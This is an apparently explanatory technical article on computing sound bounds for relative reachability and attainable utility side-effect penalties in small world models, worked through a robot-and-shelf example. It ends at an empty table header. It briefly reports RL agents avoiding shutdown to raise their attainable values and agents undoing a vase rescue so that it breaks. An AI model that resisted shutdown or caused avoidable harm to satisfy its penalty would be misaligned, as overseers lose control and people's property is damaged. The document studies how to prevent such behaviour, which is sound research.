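# Computing sound bounds on discounted reachability and optimal auxiliary values in explicit world models

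## What is computed, and what makes a bound sound

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions to collect a numerical reward. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room might break a vase on the way because its reward doesn't account for the vase. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure side effects without needing a list of things that must stay intact. Each compares what the agent can still achieve after its action with what it could have achieved by doing nothing. The designer subtracts the difference, or some multiple of it, from the reward.

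Finding that difference requires solving a separate planning problem for each state the agent might want to reach or each alternative reward it might want to collect. In a finite model with known probabilities, each problem has an exact answer, but programs usually stop before reaching it and return an approximation with unknown error. A sound bound is a number that is provably no greater than, or provably no less than, the exact answer, however early the program stops.

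### A world model with three states

The world model is a finite Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state x and action a, the probability p(z|x,a) that the next state is z. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that matters. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

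Take a robot and one fragile object, which is on a shelf, on the floor, or broken.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Any | wait | the same state |
| Shelf | place | Floor |
| Shelf | drop | Floor (0.9) or Broken (0.1) |
| Floor | lift | Shelf (0.8), Floor (0.1) or Broken (0.1) |

Nothing leads out of Broken. "Wait" is the do-nothing action that both measures need.

A reward function r assigns a number r(x,a) to taking action a in state x. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The optimal value V(x) is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can achieve from x. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, V(x) is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9.

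The Q-value Q(x,a) is the expected total when the agent takes a first and acts optimally afterwards:

Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + γ Σ_z p(z|x,a) V(z)

An optimal agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so

V(x) = max_a Q(x,a).

Substituting the first formula into the second gives the Bellman equation, which relates each state's value to the values of its possible successors. For γ below 1, this equation has exactly one solution. The optimal value is therefore a definite number even if nobody has calculated it, so it makes sense to ask whether a claimed bound lies above or below it.

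### Reachability and relative reachability

Older methods for avoiding irreversible damage checked whether the agent could still return to some reference state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that this test cannot distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, since either makes the reference state unreachable. In one of the paper's gridworlds (small simulated grids of squares), the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it to the side and pushing it into a corner are both irreversible, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box, so both receive the maximum penalty even though only the corner push does serious damage. The paper instead proposes measuring how much harder every state has become to reach.

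The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x;y) = max_π E[γ_r^N],

where the maximum runs over policies π, N is the number of steps until the agent first reaches y, and γ_r is the reachability discount factor, at most 1. With γ_r below 1 a target counts for less the longer it takes to reach, and a target that the agent never reaches contributes zero. The recursion has the same shape as the Bellman equation:

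R(y;y) = 1, and R(x;y) = γ_r max_a Σ_z p(z|x,a) R(z;y) for x ≠ y.

Set γ_r = 0.9 and ask how well the robot can get the object from the floor back to the shelf. Waiting only wastes time, so the best action is to lift. A lift succeeds with probability 0.8, leaves things as they were with probability 0.1, and otherwise breaks the object for good:

R(Floor;Shelf) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × R(Floor;Shelf) + 0.1 × 0).

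Collecting terms gives 0.91 × R(Floor;Shelf) = 0.72, so R(Floor;Shelf) = 0.72/0.91 = 0.791. In the other direction, "place" always succeeds in one step, so R(Shelf;Floor) = 0.9.

The broken state is also a target. The quickest way to reach it is to keep dropping and lifting the object. Each action breaks the object with probability 0.1, so from either intact state the reachability R satisfies R = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9R), which gives R = 0.09/0.19 ≈ 0.474.

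| From | to Shelf | to Floor | to Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1 | 0.9 | 0.474 |
| Floor | 0.791 | 1 | 0.474 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Relative reachability compares two rows of this table. One row belongs to the state x that the agent has brought about, the other to a baseline state b:

d(x;b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(b;y) − R(x;y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. Losses count and gains do not.

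Using the starting state as the baseline fails wherever things change by themselves. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and agents with this baseline learned to take the dish off the belt because eating the sushi is irreversible. Using the state that would exist if the agent had never acted causes a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt then puts it back to be smashed, because the vase is broken in the baseline state and the agent incurs a penalty at every step while it is intact. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the baseline that avoids both problems, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing for just this one step.

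For "place", the agent's state is Floor and the baseline state is Shelf. The reachability of Shelf falls from 1 to 0.791, a loss of 0.209. Floor becomes easier to reach, which counts as zero loss, and the reachability of Broken doesn't change. The relative reachability of "place" is therefore 0.209/3 = 0.070.

The outcome of "Drop" is random, and the definition doesn't say whether to average over outcomes before or after computing the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compute the penalty for the state that actually follows, which gives 0.070 if the object lands intact and (1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.633 if it breaks, or 0.126 on average. Averaging the reachabilities first and then taking the losses gives 0.096. The difference comes from the Floor target, which becomes more reachable in the likely case and less reachable in the unlikely one. The gain cancels the loss if the reachabilities are averaged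 first, but not if gains have already been set to zero. Readers of a bound on the penalty of a random action therefore need to know which of the two quantities it bounds.

Some actions cause damage only later, as when the agent puts a vase on a moving belt and the vase breaks two steps afterwards. To catch this, Krakovna and colleagues run the model forward from both states with the agent doing nothing, and replace each reachability with a weighted average along that run: (1−γ) times the sum of γ^k times the reachability from the state after k further steps. In the shelf world, waiting changes nothing, so the average equals the original value. In a world with moving parts, every state along those runs needs its own values.

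### Attainable utility, PENALTY and SCALE

Getting to a state is only one thing an agent might want. Turner and colleagues let the designer supply a finite set of auxiliary rewards R_1, R_2 and so on, which the agent does not have to maximise, and measure how far an action changes the best total it could collect under each. With Q_i for the optimal Q-value under R_i, and ∅ for doing nothing:

PENALTY(s,a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

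SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s,∅)

The agent then maximises its own reward minus λ × PENALTY/SCALE, where λ sets how cautious it is. This method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The auxiliary rewards don't have to be meaningful. In the experiments, each trial used thirty random ones by default, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

PENALTY is divided by SCALE because the size of a reward is arbitrary. Doubling all of R_1 doubles its Q-values without changing what an agent would do to maximize it. Turner and colleagues offer this form of SCALE for auxiliary rewards that are positive everywhere. Without that condition, the ratio can be undefined. For example, if the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that begins on Shelf and 0 otherwise, both PENALTY and SCALE are zero in the state Broken.

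On the shelf itself this reward causes no trouble. At γ = 0.9 the robot that waits collects 1 at every step forever, so V(Shelf) = 10 and Q(Shelf,wait) = 10. From the floor it has to lift first, and V(Floor) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × V(Floor)), which gives 7.2/0.91 = 7.912. Hence

Q(Shelf,place) = 1 + 0.9 × 7.912 = 8.12.

PENALTY for "place" is 10 − 8.12 = 1.88. SCALE is 10, so PENALTY / SCALE is 0.188. For "drop", the Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 7.912 = 7.41, so PENALTY is 10 − 7.41 = 2.59.

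PENALTY takes the absolute difference, so it counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because of shutdown, even though becoming better able to do the right thing seems harmless in itself. If a human switches the agent off when it does nothing, then avoiding shutdown raises nearly every auxiliary value, and a measure that ignored gains would not penalize the agent for this.

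Figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. Krakovna and colleagues restate attainable utility as the average difference between the *values* of two states, while PENALTY is a sum of differences between the *Q-values* of two actions. For "place", the state version gives 10 − 7.912 = 2.09 and the action version gives 1.88. The auxiliary reward here depends only on the current state, so the immediate reward is the same for both actions and cancels, leaving γ times the difference in next-state values.

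### When the two measures agree

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls relative reachability a special case of AUP. This is true only under some conditions, which any computation must account for.

Give each state y its own indicator reward, 1 for every step that begins in y and 0 elsewhere, and use the same discount factor for both measures. An agent that starts elsewhere collects nothing until it first arrives in y, say after N steps. From then on the best it can do is V_y(y), the value of already being there, discounted by γ^N. Taking the best policy on both stretches gives

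V_y(x) = R(x;y) × V_y(y).

The last factor, V_y(y), depends on how often the agent can occupy the target. If the agent can hold the target forever, it collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, so V_y(y) = 1/(1−γ) and the indicator reward is worth R(x;y)/(1−γ). The shelf is such a target, so V(Floor) = 7.912 is exactly ten times R(Floor;Shelf). If the agent can visit the target only once, V_y(y) = 1 and the value equals the reachability. Krakovna and colleagues have this case in mind when they say that attainable utility generalises relative reachability provided that the agent cannot reach the state again in the same episode.

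Most targets in a realistic model fall between these two cases. Suppose the shelf tilts, so that every action there, including waiting, sends the object to the floor unbroken. The reachability of Shelf from Floor is still 0.791, because it doesn't depend on what happens after arrival. But V(Shelf) drops from 10 to 3.47 and V(Floor) from 7.91 to 2.75. Dividing reachability by 1−γ as a shortcut would still give the original values, which are now almost three times too high.

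In the original example, the robot can stay in any state by waiting, and the correspondence is exact once the other conventions match. With the three indicator rewards, "place" lowers the value for Shelf by 1.88, raises the value for Floor by 0.9, and leaves the value for Broken unchanged. Counting only losses and dividing by three gives 0.626, which is γ/(1−γ) = 9 times the relative reachability of 0.070. PENALTY also counts gains, so its total before dividing is 2.78 instead of 1.88.

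When Turner and colleagues compared relative reachability with their own method, they imitated discounted reachability by using indicator rewards and clipping the Q-values to the range from 0 to 1. This is correct if the clipping happens inside each update, because the value at the target is then fixed at 1 and the other values follow from the recursion for R. Clipping the finished values instead would turn both 10 and 7.912 into 1, so the loss from "place" would disappear.

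### Why an estimate is not enough

Approximate values may be enough for a gridworld experiment, but not for showing that an agent stays within a limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that require this kind of assurance. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier has to produce a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. A ceiling on relative reachability could naturally form part of such a specification. Relative reachability always lies between 0 and 1, and Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy one completely and has no reason to keep optimising. They grade verifiers from Level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a proof short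 enough for people to read and check. A sound bound on the probability of failure is Level 9, while a method that would converge to the correct answer if it ran forever is only Level 6. They ask for at least Level 8 where the guarantee has to be strong.

The best-known programme in this line, Safeguarded AI, has since changed course. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is backing it with £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Late in 2025 the programme dropped its plans to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple, then its director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers"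 has become less likely. The programme runs to the end of 2027 and now concentrates on verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. It still seeks bounds. One example specification in the new thesis is an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to a do-nothing counterfactual, the same kind of comparison that the side-effect measures make.

The original experiments on those measures neither sought nor provided guarantees. Krakovna and colleagues built up R from the transitions that the agent had encountered. Different states start out as mutually unreachable, and each observed transition triggers a shortest-path update that assumes a deterministic world. In the shelf example with γ_r = 0.9, a robot that has placed the object on the floor but never lifted it estimates R(Floor;Shelf) as 0 and computes a relative reachability penalty of 1/3 ≈ 0.333 for "place". After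 one lucky lift, the estimate rises to 0.9 and the penalty drops to 0.1/3 ≈ 0.033, while the exact penalty is 0.070. Under a specification that forbids any action with a penalty above 0.05, the robot would now accept an action that it should reject, and it could not detect the mistake from its own estimates.

Turner and colleagues learned their auxiliary values by Q-learning, which moves each Q-value towards the latest observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They prove that the AUP reward and its Q-values converge with probability 1, but this does not bound the error after the 6,000 episodes of an actual run. The default learning rate was 1, so each update discards the old value. This is harmless in a deterministic world. In the shelf world, once the robot has learned that Shelf is worth 10, a learning rate of 1 would set Q(Floor,lift) to 9 after a successful lift and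 to 0 after a breakage, whereas the exact value is 7.91.

Sound bounds on R(Floor;Shelf) are two numbers, L and U, with a proof that L ≤ R(Floor;Shelf) ≤ U. The proof has to cover the numbers as printed, because rounding to the nearest digit can make a correct bound false. For example, R(Floor;Shelf) is 0.79120…, so 0.791 is a sound lower bound but not a sound upper bound. Bounds can also be sound but too wide to be useful, as 0 and 1 are for every reachability. How narrow the interval has to be depends on the question. With the limit at 0.05, a proof that R(Floor;Shelf) is below 0.85 is enough to show that "place" violates the limit.

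A sound bound applies to the exact value in the model, which may differ from the value in the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a policy provably meets a specification over those n steps in the model, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this lower bound is about 0.905. Even with a flawless proof, the chance of failure can therefore be nearly one in ten, and further computation on the same model will not reduce it.

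## Choosing the reachability discount factor

The exact value that a sound bound refers to depends on both the model and the reachability discount factor γ_r, which the designer chooses. This choice determines what counts as a loss. At γ_r = 1, the agent has lost something only if its highest probability of ever reaching some state has fallen. Below 1, a state that takes longer to reach also counts as partly lost, while states that were already far away hardly count. The same action can therefore meet a limit on relative reachability at one value of γ_r and exceed it at another, even if both calculations are correct.

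### Delay and permanent loss

Suppose for now that every action has a certain outcome, so that a state n steps away has reachability γ_r^n. If an action forces a detour of k steps on the way there, the reachability falls to γ_r^(n+k), and the loss is

γ_r^n − γ_r^(n+k) = γ_r^n (1 − γ_r^k).

If the action makes the state permanently unreachable, the agent loses all of γ_r^n. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) gives relative reachability the same form for deterministic worlds.

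The table shows the loss from a 10-step detour on the way to a state 10 steps away, and the loss from never being able to reach a state that was 10 or 50 steps away.

| γ_r | Ten-step detour (n = 10) | Permanent loss (n = 10) | Permanent loss (n = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.227 | 0.349 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.086 | 0.904 | 0.605 |
| 0.996 | 0.038 | 0.961 | 0.818 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At γ_r = 0.9, the detour lowers discounted reachability by about two thirds as much as never reaching the state would. The ratio falls to about a tenth at 0.99 and about a twenty-fifth at 0.996. It equals 1 − γ_r^k, where k is the length of the detour, so it doesn't depend on how far away the state was.

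Lowering γ_r does not always make the measure more cautious. As γ_r falls from 1, the loss from a detour that adds k steps to an n-step path first grows, then shrinks because the state itself is discounted more heavily. The loss peaks where γ_r^k = n/(n+k). For n = k = 10, this is at γ_r ≈ 0.933, where the loss is 0.25. Below this value, the measure becomes less sensitive to both the detour and the permanent loss of the state.

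When γ_r is below 1, losing even a nearby state counts for slightly less. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper that defined the stepwise measure, gives an example with two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Breaking the first vase makes two states permanently unreachable, the one with both vases intact and the one with only the second broken. The agent was already in the state with both intact, so that loss counts as 1. The other state was one step away, so its loss counts as γ_r. Averaged over the four states, the penalty is (1+γ_r)/4, which is 0.475 at γ_r = 0.9 and 0.5 at γ_r = 1.

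Discounted reachability can also be interpreted as a probability. Suppose the agent's time runs out with probability 1−γ_r at every step. The probability that it still has time after N steps is γ_r^N, so R(x;y) is the highest probability of reaching y before time runs out. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues interprets the discount factor this way, as does *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which calls it the probability that the episode continues. On average, time runs out after 1/(1−γ_r) steps, which is 10 steps at γ_r = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 250 at 0.996.

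*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) applies discounting to a stricter reachability problem, in which the run also ends if the process leaves a permitted set of states. This version would suit a designer who wants to count a state as reachable only if the agent can get there without breaking anything on the way.

For any γ_r above 0, the discounted reachability of a state is positive if the agent can reach it with positive probability and 0 if it cannot. For some purposes, this distinction is enough. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) deals with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for continuous control problems in which only the sign of a value function determines whether the system can reach the target. In its numerical example, discounting changes the values but not the boundary between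 reachable and unreachable states. Relative reachability, however, adds up the sizes of losses, so a change in the values changes the result.

### The shelf example at different discount factors

With Shelf as the baseline state, the relative reachability of ending in Floor or in Broken is as follows.

| γ_r | Ending in Floor | Ending in Broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.070 | 0.633 |
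| 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.663 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.667 |

As γ_r rises, the penalty for Floor falls and the penalty for Broken rises. Broken's penalty is about nine times Floor's at γ_r = 0.9 and eighteen times at γ_r = 1.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the undiscounted measure as one that penalises only irreversible effects. "Place" looks reversible, yet its penalty at γ_r = 1 is 0.037 because lifting sometimes breaks the object. If the robot keeps lifting until the object is either back on the shelf or broken, it returns it to the shelf with probability 0.8/0.9 = 0.889. The 0.111 probability of breakage, divided by the three target states, gives the penalty of 0.037. At γ_r = 0.9, the loss for the Shelf target is 0.209, with 0.111 due to the risk of breakage and 0.098 due to delay.

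The choice of γ_r can change which actions a fixed limit allows. The earlier limit of 0.05 forbids "place" at γ_r = 0.9 but allows it at γ_r = 0.99, with the change at γ_r ≈ 0.96. A limit on relative reachability is therefore incomplete without a stated γ_r, which anyone checking a claimed bound should look for first.

### The limit as γ_r approaches 1

In the table, the values at 0.99 are already close to those at 1. This illustrates Proposition 1 of Krakovna and colleagues, by which discounted reachability approaches undiscounted reachability for any two states as γ_r approaches 1.

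For a fixed policy, the expected value of γ_r^N approaches the probability of ever reaching the target as γ_r approaches 1. This is because γ_r^N approaches 1 on runs that reach the target, where N is finite, and is 0 for every γ_r below 1 on runs that never reach it.

The policy that maximizes reachability can change with γ_r. Suppose the robot could also return the object to the shelf with a crane that never fails but takes three steps. At γ_r = 0.9, the crane gives a reachability of 0.9³ = 0.729, which is less than the 0.791 from lifting. So R(Floor;Shelf) is still 0.791, and the policy that achieves it breaks the object one time in nine. Above γ_r ≈ 0.94, the crane becomes the better choice. At γ_r = 1, the reachability of Shelf is 1, so the loss of Shelf from "place" disappears.

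The published proof assumes at this stage that the limit exists. It does, because γ_r^N never decreases as γ_r increases, so R never decreases either, and R cannot exceed 1. If π* is a policy with the highest probability of ever reaching the target, then R is at least the discounted value of π*, which approaches the undiscounted reachability as γ_r approaches 1. R is also at most the undiscounted reachability, so it approaches the same value.

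How close γ_r must be to 1 depends on the target. Discounting reduces the value of a run that reaches the target in N steps from 1 to γ_r^N, a loss of at most N(1−γ_r). The gap between undiscounted and discounted reachability is therefore at most (1−γ_r) × m, where m is the expected number of steps π* takes to reach the target, counting runs that never reach it as zero. For returning the object from the floor by lifting, m is 0.988, so the gap at γ_r = 0.9 is at most 0.099. The true gap is 0.098.

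When a target takes a long time to reach, its discounted reachability can be far below its undiscounted reachability, even if γ_r is close to 1. Suppose the agent's best policy reaches a target with probability 0.001 at each step. The agent will eventually reach it, so the undiscounted reachability is 1. The discounted reachability is 0.09 at γ_r = 0.99, 0.50 at 0.999 and 0.91 at 0.9999. In a model with such targets, γ_r = 0.99 is therefore a poor approximation of the undiscounted case.

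Simple stopping rules can give wrong answers when γ_r = 1. Discounting makes the Bellman update a contraction, so each sweep shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor. Without discounting, this need not hold, as *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* notes for a related equation. Values of γ_r just below 1 avoid this problem but generally need more sweeps than smaller values do.

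### Which bounds carry over

Every run that reaches the target adds at most 1 to the discounted reachability R_γ(x;y), and every other run adds 0, so R_γ(x;y) ≤ R_1(x;y), where R_1 is the undiscounted reachability. A lower bound computed at γ_r = 0.99 is therefore also a lower bound on the undiscounted probability.

A lower bound on the discounted value is therefore also a lower bound on the undiscounted probability. For example, if R(Floor;Shelf) is at least 0.791 at γ_r = 0.9, the robot has a policy that returns the object to the shelf with probability at least 0.791. The true probability is 0.889, so the bound is valid but loose.

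An upper bound on the discounted value can be lower than the actual probability of reaching a state. At γ_r = 0.9, the discounted reachability of Broken from Shelf is just under 0.474, so 0.474 is a sound upper bound on it. But a robot that keeps dropping and lifting the object will eventually break it, so the undiscounted reachability, which is the probability of breakage, is 1.

The discounted upper bound limits the probability that the agent reaches the target soon. A run that arrives within n steps adds at least γ_r^n to the discounted value, so if U is an upper bound on that value, the probability of arriving within n steps is at most U/γ_r^n under any policy. For Broken, the bound for the first three steps is 0.474/0.729 = 0.650, while the true maximum is 0.271. From eight steps on, the formula gives more than 1, so it provides no information.

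An upper bound on the undiscounted probability is also an upper bound on the discounted value. However, a positive lower bound on the undiscounted probability implies only that the discounted value is positive.

Losses are harder because each is a difference between two reachabilities, and discounting may reduce either of them by more. For "place", the loss of Shelf is 0.209 at γ_r = 0.9 and 0.111 at γ_r = 1, so a lower bound of 0.2 is sound for the discounted loss but not for the undiscounted one. If the object breaks, the loss of Floor is 0.9 at γ_r = 0.9 and 1 at γ_r = 1, so an upper bound of 0.9 is also sound only for the discounted loss. The same examples show that bounds on undiscounted losses don't carry over to discounted ones. The average loss over all targets has the same problem, since it falls from 0.070 to 0.037 for Floor and rises from 0.633 to 0.667 for Broken as γ_r increases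 from 0.9 to 1.

Because no probability exceeds 1, the undiscounted loss for a target is at most 1 − L, where L is a discounted lower bound on the reachability from the agent's state. For the loss of Shelf from "place", this gives 0.209 with bounds computed at γ_r = 0.9 and 0.121 with bounds computed at 0.99, against a true loss of 0.111. If the target is unreachable from both the baseline state and the agent's state, the formula gives 1 although the true loss is 0. A search of the transition graph should therefore first remove every target that is unreachable from the baseline state.

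### What the gridworld experiments found

The best-known evidence on discounting comes from two sets of gridworld experiments in 2018 and 2019. They test how an agent behaves under a penalty, not whether the penalty is computed correctly.

Krakovna and colleagues compared γ_r = 0.99 with γ_r = 1 in their Vase world, where the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. An episode lasts 20 steps, and moving does not reduce the reward. They trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and penalty, tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best one. The results are averages over 20 random seeds, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 means the vase ends up broken.

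With the inaction baseline (the state that would exist if the agent had never acted), discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided this behaviour in its truncated form, which counts only losses of reachability, but not in its absolute form, which also counts gains.

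A small calculation in the earlier version of the paper explains the failure. From the rescued state, the agent would need one more step to reach the baseline state, in which the vase is broken, and at γ_r below 1 that delay counts as a loss of 1−γ_r. Leaving the vase intact for the remaining T steps therefore incurs a total penalty of Tβ(1−γ_r), where β is the penalty weight. Breaking it incurs only the penalty for the effort of moving, m. The agent leaves the vase alone if m is larger than Tβ(1−γ_r). In the gridworld m was zero, so by this reasoning any γ_r below 1, even 0.9999, gives the agent a reason to undo its rescue. At γ_r = 1 there is no penalty for waiting, because the agent can still reach every state with a broken vase.

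Both the discounted and the undiscounted penalties performed well with the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for just that step, so this result doesn't show that discounting is a mistake in general. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that a penalty meant to catch reversible changes must use that baseline. Turner and colleagues saw the same failure when they ran relative reachability with the inaction baseline and a discount factor of 0.996 in their own version of the vase task.

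By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had also changed their view of undoing. If an agent opens a door to go to the shop and the wind will then knock over a vase, the agent should close the door behind it, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to. They recommended a baseline that runs from the start of the episode and suggested using the task reward to prevent harmful undoing, for instance by rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact. Their exact agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and caused no side effects or interference in the four gridworlds where the exact method could run. So the failure in the Vase world came from combining discounting, the inaction baseline and a reward that the agent collected only once.

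The discount factor γ in attainable utility plays a similar role to the reachability discount factor. In Turner and colleagues' Options world, the agent has to get past a crate without pushing it into a corner. With random auxiliary rewards, γ ≈ 0.996 worked best. At low γ, the penalty discouraged mere movement because the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings.

The same thing happens with reachability in a corridor. Suppose an agent in the middle of a row of 21 squares moves one square to the right. The square it left and the ten squares to the left of that are each one step farther away. Before dividing by the number of states, the losses add up to 1 − γ_r^11, which is 0.686 at γ_r = 0.9 and 0.043 at γ_r = 0.996. Permanently losing access to a single state that was five steps away gives a loss of 0.590 at γ_r = 0.9 and 0.980 at γ_r = 0.996. At γ_r = 0.9,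 a step that the agent can immediately undo therefore produces a larger loss than permanently losing that state.

Turner and colleagues also found that performance in the Options world fell as γ approached 1, which they attribute to the larger number of samples needed to learn the auxiliary values. This finding doesn't carry over to an explicit model, where the probabilities are known and a higher γ requires more computing time instead of more samples. The value 0.996 suited a small grid with episodes of at most 20 steps, so it isn't a recommendation for other worlds. For attainable utility, γ = 1 usually can't be used, because the total reward an agent can collect may then be infinite. Krakovna and colleagues left this case out of their experiments because of convergence problems.

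### A procedure for setting γ_r

The designer can derive γ_r from two judgements about the application: the longest acceptable delay and the distance of the farthest option that must still count. If delay does not matter in itself, γ_r = 1 is the right choice. Otherwise, the following steps give a value.

1. Express both quantities in steps of the model. The meaning of γ_r depends on the length of a step. A value of 0.9 per minute corresponds to 0.9^(1/60) ≈ 0.9982 per second, so a value taken from another model needs converting first.

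2. Decide what share ε of a permanent loss the longest acceptable delay of k steps may cost. The condition 1 − γ_r^k ≤ ε gives γ_r ≥ (1−ε)^(1/k). For a delay of 10 steps and a share of 5%, γ_r must be at least 0.9949.

3. Decide how much losing the farthest relevant option, n steps away, must count at least. If that amount is δ, the condition γ_r^n ≥ δ gives γ_r ≥ δ^(1/n). For an option 50 steps away that must count at least 0.5, γ_r must be at least 0.9863.

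4. Take the larger of the two results and round up. Here this gives γ_r = 0.995, at which the ten-step delay costs 4.9% of a permanent loss and the option 50 steps away counts 0.778.

5. If some longer delay is unacceptable, check that it still counts enough. A delay of 200 steps that must cost at least half as much as a permanent loss requires γ_r ≤ 0.5^(1/200) ≈ 0.9965. The value 0.995 satisfies this too.

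6. Check the effect of many small delays. Suppose an ordinary step takes the agent one step farther from 500 states. Before averaging, this can cost up to 500 × 0.005 = 2.5 at γ_r = 0.995, about three times as much as permanently losing the option 50 steps away. To be certain that the ordinary step costs less, γ_r has to be at least about 0.9982.

In this example, the last check conflicts with the ceiling of 0.9965, so no single γ_r meets all the requirements. The designer could give important states more weight in the average, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest when people value some states much more than others. Alternatively, the designer could set two limits, one on undiscounted relative reachability to catch permanent losses and one on a discounted version to catch long delays. This requires two sets of bounds, but avoids having to find one γ_r that catches both. Either way, the designer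 should fix γ_r before seeing the penalties, because in the shelf world raising it from 0.95 to 0.97 turns a forbidden action into an allowed one.

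## Bounding one discounted value from both sides

Once the designer has chosen a discount factor below 1, a program can enclose the value of one target or one auxiliary reward between two bounds by repeating a single update. The update recomputes each state's value from the current values v of its successors. For a target y it is the recursion for reachability, read as an instruction:

(Tv)(y) = 1, and (Tv)(x) = γ_r max_a Σ_z p(z|x,a) v(z) for x ≠ y.

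For an auxiliary reward r it is

(Tv)(x) = max_a [r(x,a) + γ Σ_z p(z|x,a) v(z)].

T is the Bellman operator, and one application of it to all states is a sweep. Below, γ stands for whichever discount factor applies. Ordinary value iteration sweeps one vector of values until it stops changing much. To get bounds, the program sweeps two:

1. Set every entry of the lower vector L to 0. Set every entry of the upper vector U to 1 for reachability, or to 1/(1−γ) for an auxiliary reward between 0 and 1. For reachability, the target's own entry is 1 in both vectors.
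2. Replace L by TL and U by TU.
3. Stop if U − L is small enough in the states of interest. Otherwise repeat step 2.

### Why the bounds are sound and why they meet

The bounds are sound because T is monotone. If v ≤ w in every state, then Tv ≤ Tw, because T only takes averages with non-negative weights, multiplies by γ, adds rewards and takes maxima. The exact value V satisfies TV = V, so if L ≤ V before a sweep, then TL ≤ TV = V after it. The same argument keeps U above V. Since the starting vectors satisfy L ≤ V ≤ U, the program can stop after any number of sweeps with sound bounds.

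The bounds converge because the update is a contraction. Let g be the largest gap U(x) − L(x) in any state. For each action, the averages of U and L over the next states differ by at most g, so the maxima over actions also differ by at most g. Multiplying by γ gives a new gap of at most γg. After k sweeps, the gap is at most γ^k times the starting gap. *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) treats contractions and order-preserving maps more generally.

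*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues, 2018) describes the two-vector method for undiscounted probabilities. Without discounting, the upper vector can get stuck above the exact value if the model has end components, which are sets of states where the agent can stay forever. This cannot happen when γ is below 1.

The γ^k rule gives the number of sweeps in advance. The following numbers are always enough to bring the gap down to 0.001 in every state.

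| γ | Reachability | Auxiliary reward in [0,1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 1,146 |
| 0.996 | 1,724 | 3,102 |

Auxiliary rewards take longer because their starting gap is 1/(1−γ) instead of 1. The steep growth near γ = 1 can occur in actual runs, not only in the proof's bound. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) gives a three-state example in which the agent can take one large penalty now or a penalty of 1 at every later step. The single penalty is slightly smaller than the discounted total of the repeated ones, but value iteration from zero selects the repeated penalties for about log(1−γ)/log γ sweeps, which is 22 at γ = 0.9 and about 1,380 at γ = 0.996.

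### The first sweeps for the shelf

Take R(Floor;Shelf) at γ_r = 0.9. The entry for Shelf stays at 1. In Broken the robot can only wait, so each sweep multiplies that entry by 0.9. On the floor it can wait or lift:

(Tv)(Floor) = 0.9 × max(v(Floor), 0.8 + 0.1 v(Floor) + 0.1 v(Broken)).

The first lower sweep gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the second gives 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.072) = 0.7848. The first upper sweep gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the second gives 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.882. The table rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

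| Sweep | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound with Broken set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
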